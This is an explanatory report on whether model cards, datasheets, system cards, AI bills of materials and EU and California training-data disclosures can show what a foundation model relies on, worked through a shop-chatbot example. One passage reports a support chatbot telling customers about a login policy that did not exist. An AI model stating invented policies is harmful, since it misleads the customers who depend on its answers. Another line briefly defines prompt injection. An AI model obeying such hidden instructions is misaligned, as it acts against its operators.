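# Can a list of declared inputs describe what a foundation model relies on?

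## What goes into a model's answer, and what gets declared

A foundation model is a large AI model that its developer trains on broad data and that the developer or others then adapt to many uses. Companies usually combine the model with instructions, documents and software, and buyers and regulators increasingly want a written record of these parts. Such records include model cards, datasheets and AI bills of materials. They are inventories, meaning documents that list the inputs of an AI system. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) compares its own format to an ingredient list, which is only partly apt because one of the ingredients, the model, is itself made from many others.

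Suppose a shop that sells washing machines puts a chatbot on its website. The shop rents the underlying model from an AI developer, which makes the shop the deployer. It has given the model a page of standing instructions, a search over the shop's documents (return policy, guarantee terms and manuals for the machines it stocks), and two tools, one that looks up orders and one that books repair visits. The owner has written all of this down, including the model's name and version. Each item is a declared input, meaning something the developer or deployer has named.

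A customer now writes that a fifteen-year-old machine is showing an error code. The shop never stocked that machine, and none of its manuals covers it. The chatbot replies that the code means a blocked drain pump and explains how to clear it. The reply may well be right, but it is not in the documents, the instructions or the tools. It came from the model, which is on the list, so in a thin sense the owner has declared its source. But none of the shop's lists includes the old forum threads or scanned manuals from which the model learned the code. They are an undeclared dependency, meaning something that shaped the model or its output but is missing from the inventory.

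In Copilot Studio, a product for building chatbots, Microsoft separates the "knowledge sources" that an owner adds, such as websites and uploaded files, from a setting called "Use general knowledge", which covers what the model learned in training. With the setting on, according to Microsoft's *Add knowledge to an agent*, the chatbot tries to answer even when nobody has given it the information. A chatbot with both kinds of knowledge draws on both, according to a Microsoft support article. An owner who wants answers from the listed sources alone should switch general knowledge off. This narrows what the chatbot will answer, but the model still produces every word and its training is unchanged.

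Undeclared sources can also come from the deployer's own setup. Wong (2025), in *Generative answers node “Search only selected sources” still uses unselected sources*, described a Copilot Studio chatbot with general knowledge off and its search restricted to chosen sources. It still cited a company document site that Wong had not chosen. A Microsoft moderator replied that this was by design, because the site belonged to the chatbot as a whole and the restriction only set a preference among sources. An inventory copied from the list of chosen sources would have omitted this site, for reasons unrelated to the model's training.

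### How a model is made and run

A foundation model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. During pretraining, the developer runs text, images or audio through the network. With text, the model is usually trained to predict the next word, and when a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. The result is a base model, which contains a broad range of information but isn't specialized for any particular task.

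Post-training turns the base model into one a shop could use. The developer may train it on chosen examples of good answers, or let it produce answers and then reward the desirable ones and penalise the rest. Both methods adjust the weights. Developers often use other models in these stages. An upstream model is one used to make another, either by providing its starting weights or by generating, filtering or judging its training data, and it can be several steps removed. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) traced one such chain behind SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face. Its developers list FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, among the training data. Those pages were selected using a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, which had been trained on ratings produced by Llama, a model from Meta. SmolLM3's documentation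 page does not name Llama as a source.

Training produces weights, which do not include the training text but retain much of its content in some form. Parametric knowledge is information that training has stored in the weights and that is available without anyone supplying it in the prompt. The error code was an example. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) explains that the weights hold such knowledge only implicitly, which makes it hard to update or trace to a source. The weights contain no labelled entry for the drain pump that an engineer could open and follow back to a forum thread.

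Everything else arrives at run time and is called the context. It starts with the system prompt, which gives standing instructions ahead of the customer's message, such as to be polite, discuss only the shop's products, and never promise a refund. Software then searches the shop's documents for passages that resemble the question and adds them to the context, so that the model can base its answer on them. This is called retrieval-augmented generation.

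OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes the extra steps in a tool call. A message in the context lists the available tools and how to call each one. Suppose a customer asks where an order is. The model generates a message to the order-lookup tool that includes the order number. An ordinary program runs the lookup, and its result is added to the conversation as a new message. The model then runs again on the longer conversation, and may call another tool or write its reply. The weights stay the same throughout, while the context grows with each message. Every answer depends on both, but the shop's inventory of inputs describes the context in detail and contains almost nothing about the weights.

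### Who can see which part

The shop is not at fault for what it leaves out, because no one outside the AI developer knows everything about the training, and possibly no one, including the developer, knows everything that contributed to a given answer.

In the European Union, developers who sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to keep a standard record of each model. The *Model Documentation Form* marks which items are for companies that build on the model and which are for regulators. Under the Code's *Transparency Chapter*, regulators receive theirs only on request and under duties of confidentiality. A company like the shop learns the type of data, the broad categories it came from (such as web crawling or user data) and how the developer cleaned it. Regulators, but not the shop, can request a description of the main training steps and of how the developer obtained and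 selected the data, including any models used to generate it. The AI Act separately requires a public summary of the training content.

At run time, the shop knows its own prompt and documents, but its customers usually do not. Even the shop may not know everything in the context. OpenAI reserves the right to insert its own system messages, and warns that "developers", its term for companies like the shop that use its service, may not know that these messages exist or what they contain. Some OpenAI models also write hidden reasoning before the reply, which the shop and the customer see only in summary, if at all.

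| | AI developer | Deployer (the shop) | User | EU regulators, through the form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Yes, though not always its whole ancestry | Types, broad source categories, cleaning methods | Public summary | More detail, on request |
| Weights | Yes | Only if downloadable | Only if downloadable | No |
| AI developer's own system messages | Yes | Possibly not | Possibly not | No |
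| Shop's system prompt | Passes through its service | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Retrieved documents and tool results | Pass through its service | Yes | Sometimes | No |

The last column is mostly empty because the form describes a model, and the shop's prompt and documents belong to a system that someone else has built on that model.

### Correct lists and complete lists

A declaration is correct if everything on the list went into the model or its answers, and complete if the list includes everything that went in. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for training data in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. They use the statistical terms "precision" for whether the developer used the data it disclosed and "recall" for whether it disclosed all the data it used.

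A list can be correct or complete without being both. If the shop switches off its repair-booking tool and forgets to update the inventory, the list is no longer correct, though it may still be complete. More often, a list is correct but incomplete. Anthropic's *System prompts* page is an example, because it correctly declares only some of what goes into Claude's context. For each current Claude model, Anthropic publishes one version of the core system prompt, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. Unlike the publishers of most incomplete lists, Anthropic tells readers what is missing, which is that other chats use other versions that it does not publish.

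Completeness is the harder standard to define, partly because it isn't always clear what counts as having gone into a model. Adhikesaven and colleagues distinguish direct dependencies, which affect a model's training or weights, from indirect ones, which influence the developer's decisions without entering the training. A model that generated practice problems for training is a direct dependency, while one that scored two draft versions so that the developer could keep the better one is indirect. Whether the scoring model belongs on a complete list depends on what the list is for. Adhikesaven and colleagues also found upstream models that, in several cases, the original developers had not known about, so a developer can sign an incomplete list in good faith.

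Requiring a list to be complete also doesn't determine how detailed its entries must be. "Text from the public web" might cover every page from which the model learned about washing machines, and a developer could call that entry correct and complete, but it wouldn't help anyone find out where the drain-pump answer came from.

### What "relies on" can mean

Even if the shop's list were correct, complete and detailed, whether it described what the chatbot relies on would depend on what "relies on" means.

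In one sense, which this report calls provenance reliance, an output relies on an input if the input was used at any point to make the model or the output. For example, a customer in the EU asks a shop's chatbot how long the legal guarantee on a new machine lasts. A search finds the shop's guarantee page and adds it to the context, and the chatbot answers "two years" and cites the page. The answer relies on the page in the provenance sense because the page was part of the process, and a good log would be enough to prove that it was.

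Counterfactual reliance also requires that the model or the output would have been different without the input. The guarantee page may not meet this condition, because the two-year rule appears all over the web and the model could very likely have given it without the page. But suppose the shop accepts returns for 45 days, an unusual period that it chose itself. Without the policy page, the chatbot could only give that number by luck, so its answer does rely on the page counterfactually. The shop's inventory lists both pages without showing this difference.

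Citations also do not show whether an answer came from a document or from the model's parametric knowledge. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that is asked for Germany's capital, answers "Berlin" and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The text would be the same whether the model took the answer from the document or produced it from parametric knowledge and attached a document that happened to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

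Testing what a model would answer without the guarantee page could mean deleting the page or changing it to read "three years". The two tests can give different results. If the page is deleted, the answer might stay at two years because the model fills the gap from its weights, but if the page is changed, the answer might become three because the model follows the page. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a fact throughout the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. A model that gave the false value had drawn on the passages, and a model that repeated the original had drawn on its weights. Across the six models they tested, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from the weights. So an answer can come from the weights even when the context holds a passage on that point, and any claim of counterfactual reliance has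 to specify what the input is being compared with.

The same care applies to training data. If two hundred forum threads discuss the error code, removing any one of them would probably not change the answer, but removing all of them might well eliminate it. The answer therefore has provenance reliance on each thread, but counterfactual reliance only on the group.

Knowing a model's inputs is different from being able to predict its behaviour. A reader might know every input to a shop's chatbot, and even which inputs affected its past answers, and still be unable to say what it will tell a customer who wants to return a machine on day 46 because of a death in the family. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reported a real case that year at the software company behind the coding assistant Cursor. Customers who kept getting logged out wrote to support, and a chatbot called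 "Sam" told them this was expected behaviour under a new login policy. No such policy existed, so someone who had read all the company's policies would not have predicted that answer. An employee who has watched the shop's chatbot for a month, on the other hand, could probably predict most of its replies without knowing any of its inputs.

People tend to give one of three answers when asked whether an inventory can describe what a model relies on. Some hold that a list is a sound basis for judging a model if it is full enough, so a poor inventory should be made more complete. The comparison with an ingredient list suggests this view, although the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group wants its list for the narrower purpose of tracking vulnerabilities and reducing security risks. Sceptics reply that even a complete list cannot describe behaviour, because people cannot work out from the inputs what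 a model will learn from them. Others hold that reliance has to be measured by changing inputs and recording what happens to the outputs, and that no declaration from the developer can replace this measurement.

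## What datasheets, model cards, system cards and AI bills of materials ask for

The inventories now in use were designed for narrower purposes than determining what a model relies on. They were meant to help, for example, an engineer choose a dataset, a security team find a vulnerable component or a copyright holder look for their own work. Those purposes explain most of what each format includes and leaves out.

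### Datasheets and model cards

In the electronics industry, every component comes with a datasheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset should come with one too. A dataset's creators would answer questions in prose under seven headings: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing (which includes cleaning and labelling), uses, distribution and maintenance. The more demanding questions include who collected the data and how much they earned, whether the dataset is a sample of something larger, whether the people in it consented and can withdraw, and whether it depends on web pages that may disappear.

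A reader would learn a lot about one dataset from a full set of answers, but not which models had trained on it or what those models had learned. Gebru and colleagues wrote that datasheets are not meant for tracking provenance and do not prove what a dataset contains. They also opposed automating the work, because they wanted creators to reflect on their choices while answering. Answering by hand was realistic for the two datasets they documented as examples, one of face photographs and one of film reviews. It is much harder for the creators of a crawl of billions of web pages, who could hardly say who consented to what.

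Researchers still recommend datasheets. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to require a datasheet before adding a training dataset to their registry, and *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes adding only a few questions about security.

Mitchell and colleagues proposed a similar document for models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They wanted people choosing between models to compare them on fairness as well as accuracy, so they asked developers to report performance separately for different groups of people. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) describes their model card as a page or two long. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists its nine sections: basic facts about the model, its intended use, the groups and conditions that might affect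 its performance, how the developers measured that performance, the test data, the training data, the results, ethical issues, and remaining warnings or advice.

Only one of these sections describes what the model learned from, and none is specifically for upstream models. Much of the rest concerns how well the model performs and for whom, which is arguably more useful for predicting its behaviour than further detail about its inputs. One of the original example cards describes a smile detector trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. A reader could better predict how the detector will handle an older person's face from a measured error rate for older people than from the name of the collection.

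Model cards are now the usual documentation for open models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site that offers a web tool for writing the cards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 of these cards and found that they had a moderate effect on model downloads. Developers vary in how much of the card they complete.

### System cards

Large AI companies publish a much longer document, the system card, with their leading models. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the research centre Simula, describes system cards as technical reports on how companies develop, evaluate and deploy AI systems. System cards have no common template, so each company largely decides what to include.

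Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Nearly all of it reports tests, on subjects such as biological weapons, hacking, honesty, office work and the model's welfare. The section on training data and process consists of two paragraphs and a knowledge cutoff date. According to that section, Anthropic trained the model on "a proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Anthropic names its web crawler there and lists some of the crawler's rules, such as staying off pages that require a login, but it does not name any dataset, website or upstream model, or give proportions. For the previous versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture, and training data and methods as undisclosed.

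This makes the system card a poor inventory, but it can still help someone predict what the model will do. For example, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines to answer closed-book factual questions, which it has to answer from its weights, less often than Mythos 5 did, and so gives both more correct answers and more incorrect ones. The owner of the washing-machine shop from the previous section could learn from this, but not from a list of training sources, to expect a confident reply about an old error code and that some such replies will be wrong.

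The same document shows why describing the model alone isn't enough. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards, which block certain requests about biology and hacking in the version for general use. An inventory that identified only the weights would treat them as one product.

### From software parts lists to AI bills of materials

The AI bill of materials (AIBOM) comes from computer security. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, including the components inside other components. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used library, a company with good SBOMs can search them to find which of its programs contain the library.

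The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies currently expect a software bill of materials (SBOM) to give each component's name, producer, version, identifiers, licence, dependencies and hash (*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, 2026). A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, so anyone with a copy can check that it is the same file. The hash contains no information about what the file does.

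CISA expects these lists to be complete enough that, if a component is not listed, the reader should be able to conclude that a newly reported flaw in it does not affect them. This is a reasonable aim for software, because its components usually remain separate files or recognisable pieces of code, and companies can use analysis tools to look for parts that the list omits. CISA even treats code copied and pasted from another project as a dependency to record. But if a model learned about a drain pump from a forum thread, there is no separate file or recognisable piece of code from the thread for a tool to find in the model.

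CISA nevertheless argued in 2023 that because AI is software, AI models and their dependencies, "including data", belong in an SBOM (quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency*, 2026). The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies took up the idea in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Germany's agency, the BSI, published with its partners. They followed it in May 2026 with *Software Bill of Materials for AI: Minimum Elements*. France's agency, ANSSI, expects the minimum elements document to change as the technology does (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

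### The G7 minimum elements

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group recommends fifty elements, in seven clusters, beyond those in an ordinary SBOM. None is mandatory, but the law firm Morgan Lewis suggests in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that following them could help companies meet some of their EU AI Act duties.

The metadata cluster describes the list itself, including its author, date and digital signature. The system-level properties describe the whole AI system, including its intended application, its components and how data flows between them. The models cluster identifies each model and describes its architecture, training techniques, licence and limitations. The datasets cluster identifies and describes each dataset, including whether it contains personal or copyrighted material. The infrastructure cluster lists the supporting software and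 links to a list of hardware. The security cluster records protective measures and known vulnerabilities, and the performance cluster records measurements such as uptime and resistance to manipulation.

Each model's description includes its lineage, which covers upstream models. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's examples are a predecessor that the developer fine-tuned and a model whose outputs the developer used to train the new one (distillation). The dataset provenance element covers where the data came from, how the creator collected, cleaned and labelled it, and, for synthetic data, how it was generated. Another element lists the software used to prepare the dataset, such as labelling and filtering tools.

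SmolLM3's developers could use these elements to record Llama, the model whose ratings helped select their mathematical web pages, either among the dataset's labelling steps or among its filtering tools. But no element specifically requests the names of models that judged or filtered the data, and the G7 text doesn't specify how many steps back an author should go, so a developer could fill in every element in good faith and still leave Llama out.

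Several elements also accept a link in place of an answer. For training techniques, the suggested entry is a link to documentation, such as a model card "if such information is present". An AIBOM for a closed model may therefore contain no more about training than the developer's card. The training section of Fable 5.1's system card, for example, is two paragraphs long.

The G7 agencies tell authors to mark four of the elements, including the model's version and its hash, as unknown if they lack the information. They give no such instruction for any element about datasets. Two months later, CISA went further in its guidance for all software and told authors to state, for any missing field, whether they don't know the information or are withholding it. This distinction is useful for foundation models because the shop doesn't know which websites its model learned from, while the AI developer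 knows many of them and has chosen not to publish the list. If the shop's AIBOM just lists the websites as "unknown", a reader could easily conclude that nobody knows.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered adding an element for autonomy, meaning how far a system can make decisions by itself, because this would help people judge how much damage a compromised system could do. It decided against a separate element, noting that different jurisdictions may address autonomy in other ways, such as safety requirements. It also states that an AIBOM alone is not sufficient to improve security and must be used with vulnerability scanners, security advisories and similar tools. This warning concerns only security, and the agencies don't claim that their list would explain or predict a model's answers.

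The document has no field for system prompts. It mentions prompts only in an example of a security control against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. An author could mention the system prompt under the flow of data or the system's components, or add an element for it, since the agencies allow extra ones. But an author could also fill in all fifty elements as written without revealing that a system prompt exists. General SBOM practice doesn't require disclosure either, because CISA lets authors leave out files that are not code. They may include configuration files that matter for security, and a system prompt could reasonably count as one.

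### What the EU and California require

The G7 list is voluntary, but two laws require developers to publish information about training data. In the EU, providers of general-purpose AI models have to fill in a form that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The form's main purpose, according to the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), is to help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, exercise their rights. The resulting summary has to be comprehensive without being technically detailed. The Commission limited the detail further to protect trade secrets, so how much a developer has to reveal depends on where the data came from.

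| Source of the training data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, meaning over 3% of all the public datasets used for that medium (such as text or images); a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licences, and for which media |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
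| Web pages it collected itself | Crawler names, purposes and behaviour; dates; kinds of site; the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| User data | Whether it used any, from which services, and in which media |
| Synthetic data | Whether it made any; the names of generating models that are on the market; information about other generating models |
| Anything else | A description in prose |

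Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. All developers also have to describe the languages in the data, give the date of the newest data, and explain how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

The figures for size are coarse. For text, the developer ticks one of three boxes, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so two models in that box could differ ten-thousandfold in how much text they were trained on. The European Commission does not require developers to disclose the exact mix of sources, so a reader might learn that a repair forum was among the top domains but not how much of the training data came from it.

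The section on synthetic data covers training directly on another model's outputs, but not using models to clean or enrich data. A developer who trained on FineMath, the collection behind SmolLM3, would have to name it if it passed the 3% threshold, but the exclusion would probably cover the use of Llama's ratings to select its pages. Documents that a model retrieves at run time are also outside the mandatory sections, unless the model actively learns from them. The European Commission acknowledges that these documents may significantly influence outputs, so it lets developers disclose them voluntarily.

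California's law, Assembly Bill 2013, took effect in January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems released since 2022 that are available to people in the state. California's *Civil Code section 3111* requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers at least twelve items:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose
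- the number of data points, for which a general range is enough
- the types of data points
- whether the data include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material
- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate consumer information
- any cleaning or other processing, and its purpose
- the period of collection
- the dates when the developer first used the datasets
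- whether the developer used synthetic data

California's list is long, but most items allow a short answer. The law has no equivalent of the EU's thresholds for naming datasets and domains, and a developer who used synthetic data does not have to name the model that generated it. Parker points out in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* that the law never defines "high-level". A developer could plausibly read the first item as requiring a list of companies and websites, or as requiring only "publicly available web data". California requires more than the EU does on a few points, such as when the developer first used the data and what purpose the data serve.

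The law could also apply to some deployers. The law firm Jones Day (2025), in *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models*, notes that "developer" includes anyone who substantially modifies a generative AI system. A shop that retrained its rented model on past customer conversations might therefore have to describe those conversations. A shop that only wrote a system prompt and added manuals would have no training data of its own to report, and neither law would require it to publish the prompt or the manuals.

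### An AIBOM for the shop's chatbot

The table below shows the main G7 elements for the shop's chatbot, with invented entries. In this example, the owner has copied everything the AI developer publishes.

| Item | G7 element | Entry | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | System name and version | "Shop Assistant 3.2" | Precise |
| Search software | Infrastructure software | Name, version 4.1.7, file hash | Precise |
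| Order-lookup and repair-booking tools | System components, system data flow | Names, versions, addresses of their interfaces | Precise |
| Return policy, guarantee terms, manuals | System components, as a database | 212 files, with a hash for each | Precise |
| Rented model | Model name, version and producer | Developer's name and a dated version | Precise |
| The model's weights | Model hash value | "Unknown" | Declared gap |
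| Upstream models | Model description (lineage) | "Based on the producer's own earlier work" | Vague |
| Post-training | Model training properties | Link to the system card | Vague |
| Pretraining data | Dataset provenance | "Public web, public and private datasets, synthetic data" | Vague |
| Shop's system prompt | None | | No field |
| AI developer's own system messages | None | | No field |
| Setting that allows answers from general knowledge | None | | No field |
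| Permission to book repairs without approval | None | | No field |

A few of these entries were judgement calls. The datasets cluster covers data used over a model's whole life cycle, and it isn't clear whether this includes manuals that the model reads only while answering a customer. The owner has listed the manuals as a database instead, and has added hashes, which the G7 agencies do not request for databases. The entry gives the model's exact version, but the shop rents the model and never receives the weights, so the owner cannot check that the version label still refers to the same file.

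The list works well for its intended purpose. If researchers announce a flaw in version 4.1.7 of the search software, the owner can find the entry within minutes and install an update. The owner can also use the hashes to check whether someone has tampered with the return policy.

The list is much less useful when a customer complains that the chatbot got the old machine's error code wrong. The entry for pretraining data has only one line about the public web. The AI developer's summary under EU law might narrow this down slightly. If a large repair forum was among the top 10% of domains, the summary would include its address, but not the threads that discussed the code. The owner would still not know whether the forum affected the answer.

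The missing fields cause a different problem, because the owner knows the information they would hold. Suppose a second shop uses the same model, software, tools and documents. In its system prompt, it tells the chatbot to offer a refund whenever a customer seems upset, while the first shop tells its chatbot never to promise one. Apart from the shops' names, their AIBOMs could be identical, including every hash.

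## What a complete list could and could not settle in principle

The two shops with matching AIBOMs and different system prompts have a problem that some notation makes easier to state. Call the training data D, the code and settings C, and the random choices R, such as the starting values of the weights and the order of the training examples. Training turns these into the weights, W:

W = T(D, C, R)

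If the developer used an upstream model, its weights or outputs count as part of D. At run time, the weights and the context, x, produce an output, y:

y = F(W, x)

Strictly speaking, F gives a probability for each possible answer, and the software usually picks one partly at random. An inventory is a summary of D, C, R and x. The two shops have different values of x but the same summary.

### Many inputs, one summary

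The same is true of training data. The shop's AIBOM described the pretraining data as "Public web, public and private datasets, synthetic data". A developer could write that line whether its web crawler had visited every appliance-repair forum or missed them all. The two resulting models could differ in whether they knew the old machine's error code, and even an expert couldn't tell from that line which one the shop had rented.

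A summary of the inputs can still settle some questions. Suppose an inventory correctly gives March as the date of the newest training data. If nothing in the context is newer, the model cannot contain information about a recall that the manufacturer announced in August. This is true for every one of the thousands of datasets that would fit that date. In general, a summary settles a question if every set of inputs that fits the summary would give the same answer. A summary that leaves a question open can still make some answers more likely. For example, a model with a large repair forum among its top sources is more likely to be right about error codes than one without.

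Adding detail until the list includes every document would complete only D. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained three models on the same data with the same settings, and changed only the random seed, a number from which a program generates its random choices. The models scored almost the same on standard tests, but a classifier that read samples of their writing picked the right model 46% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. So a complete list of the data doesn't determine the weights. The difference between the models is modest and seems to lie mostly in how often they use particular words, so the experiment doesn't show that a new seed would change what a model learns about drain pumps. Other experiments, covered later, have produced different models from datasets that merely look alike.

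### Rebuilding a model from its record

The best argument for the inventory starts from the equation for W. If the record contains all of D, C and R, anyone with enough computing power can repeat the training and should get the same model. The record would then completely determine the model's behaviour, because the same weights and context give the same probabilities for every answer.

Software engineers already have a standard called reproducible builds, under which anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets an identical program, down to the last bit. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) proposes extending this standard to AI. Its list of what someone would need to rebuild a model is longer than most inventories: the training code, the dataset, the settings, the random numbers the program actually drew, every piece of supporting software and the exact hardware.

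The hardware matters because of rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. But if it added the two 4s first and then added 1,000, it would get 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A graphics chip splits a long sum into thousands of parts and combines them in an order that depends on the chip. Training involves an enormous number of such sums, and each step starts from the results of the one before.

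These tiny differences add up. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) retrained a model with a billion weights from its released data, code and seed. They confirmed that the starting weights and the order of the data matched the original exactly. By the end of training, the distance between the new weights and the original ones was 94% of the distance for a model trained with a different seed. In a separate test, two runs on the same machine had already diverged after the first step. The attempt to rebuild the model failed, although the 94% probably overstates the difference in behaviour, because very different weights can still produce similar answers.

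Engineers can solve this problem, though, by adding the order of the sums to C. The software described in *Levanter* (Hall, Zhou and Liang, 2023) gives identical training runs as long as the code, data and hardware configuration stay the same. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports exact matches across three types of graphics chip, for models with up to 117 million weights. At a much larger scale, the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic software for training and running the model.

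The most complete example so far comes from the company Gensyn. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026, *OPEN-1B*) trained a model with 1.6 billion weights and published its pretraining data, its code and the weights from every hundredth step. They fixed the order of every sum. They also calculated each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence, because different chips turn the same seed into different numbers. Anyone can therefore replay any of the 80,957 training steps on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same result.

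Running a model raises the same difficulty as training one. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times with the random choice of words switched off and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and then began to diverge. They differed because the load on the server kept changing. The server processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests affects how it adds up its numbers. When the company switched to software that avoids this, all 1,000 answers were the same.

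A record that includes the data themselves, the order in which numbers are added and the conditions on the server would fix what a model does, because it would leave nothing to vary.

### Why a rebuildable model can still surprise people

Information that fixes a model's behaviour may not let anyone predict it. A hash of the weights, for example, identifies a single file and therefore fixes what the model would do in every possible context, but nobody could work out from those few dozen characters whether the chatbot will accept a return on day 46.

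A full training record contains far more information than a hash, but a reader who wants to predict the model's behaviour from it faces much the same difficulty. Nobody can read billions of documents and work out the resulting weights in their head. The general method is to train a model on the documents and then run it. Someone who already has access to the model can skip the training and test it directly, so a perfect record adds little to what they could learn about its behaviour in an afternoon.

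Rebuilding also takes a lot of computing. Chang and colleagues needed about 745 hours of computing on high-end graphics chips for each full run of their small model, or about four days on a machine with eight chips. They note that another group used about 15,000 hours on an older type of chip to train each of its models with seven billion weights. Exact rebuilding can take even more. *OPEN-1B* took about five times as much computing as ordinary training would have, partly because its sums have to match across different makes of chip, and its developers consider it infeasible to replay the whole run on one machine. They propose that many people each check a few steps. This is useful for proving how a model was trained, but it doesn't help a shop owner predict an answer.

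Many advocates of openness accept a looser standard. The Open Source AI Definition, which the Open Source Initiative published in 2024, requires developers to release their code and weights, and to describe their data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system from the same or similar data. Hatta explains that this was a compromise, because developers often have no right to redistribute the data. Critics objected that a similar dataset is not the original. An equivalent system may also be a poor guide to the original's behaviour, because two models can be equivalent on average and differ on the question someone cares about. The three models that Suzuki and colleagues trained would probably pass as equivalent on their test scores, but we can't tell from those scores whether all three would give the same advice about an old washing machine.

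### Questions that need only provenance

Defenders of inventories can reasonably reply that many people who want one aren't trying to predict anything. If a dataset's licence forbids commercial use, a company that trained a commercial model on it may have broken the licence whether or not the data changed the weights. If someone discovers that an upstream model was tampered with, a security team needs to know which of its products used that model, and can investigate the effects afterwards. Both are questions about provenance reliance, which a correct and complete list answers.

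How detailed the list has to be depends on the question. Shen and colleagues matched common goals of transparency policy to the least disclosure that would serve each one. Someone who wants to avoid products trained on personal data needs only a statement of whether the data include any. Someone who wants to know whether their own name appears in the data needs what they call membership access, the ability to submit a document and be told whether the data include it. Copyright holders need the same. To judge whether the data represent the population, an auditor needs a large random sample or the whole dataset.

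None of this requires rebuilding the model. But the reply works only for questions about inputs, and people often ask about inputs because they care about outputs. A regulator might ask for representative data to get an unbiased model. Shen and colleagues point out that representative data are neither sufficient nor necessary for this, since a developer can give extra weight to under-represented views during training. A patient may ask whether a hospital letter was in the training data, and then whether the model could repeat it to a stranger. The second question is about the model's behaviour, and knowing that the letter was in the data doesn't answer it.

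### Three documents and one fact

With a full record, someone who can run T can also run it again without a particular document, and so measure counterfactual reliance. The result is still hard to interpret when sources are redundant, like the two hundred forum threads about the error code.

Suppose three documents in the training data, A, B and C, each explain that the error code means a blocked drain pump. The model answers correctly with probability 0.9 if at least one of them is included, and with probability 0.1, by guessing, if none is. Let v(S) be the probability of a correct answer when S is the set of these documents that the developer included, with everything else unchanged.

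The simplest measure of a document's contribution is its leave-one-out effect, which is the change in the result when only that document is removed:

v(A, B, C) − v(B, C) = 0.9 − 0.9 = 0

The same is true of B and C, so removing any one document has no effect. But removing all three lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1. If each document's author asked whether the model relied on it, the developer could truthfully tell all three that the model's answer would have been the same without their document.

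*Data Shapley* (2019) criticises the leave-one-out effect for failing to divide credit fairly, and uses a measure from game theory, the Shapley value, in its place. Imagine adding the documents one at a time and noting how much each raises the probability when it arrives. A document's Shapley value is the average of this increase over every possible order. Three documents can arrive in six orders, and A comes first in two of them. When A is first, it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9. In the other four orders the model already knows the fact, so A adds nothing:

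(2 × 0.8 + 4 × 0) / 6 ≈ 0.27

B and C get the same share, and the three shares add up to 0.8. The result depends heavily on how many other documents contain the fact:

| Documents that teach the fact | Effect of removing one | Effect of removing all | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.004 |

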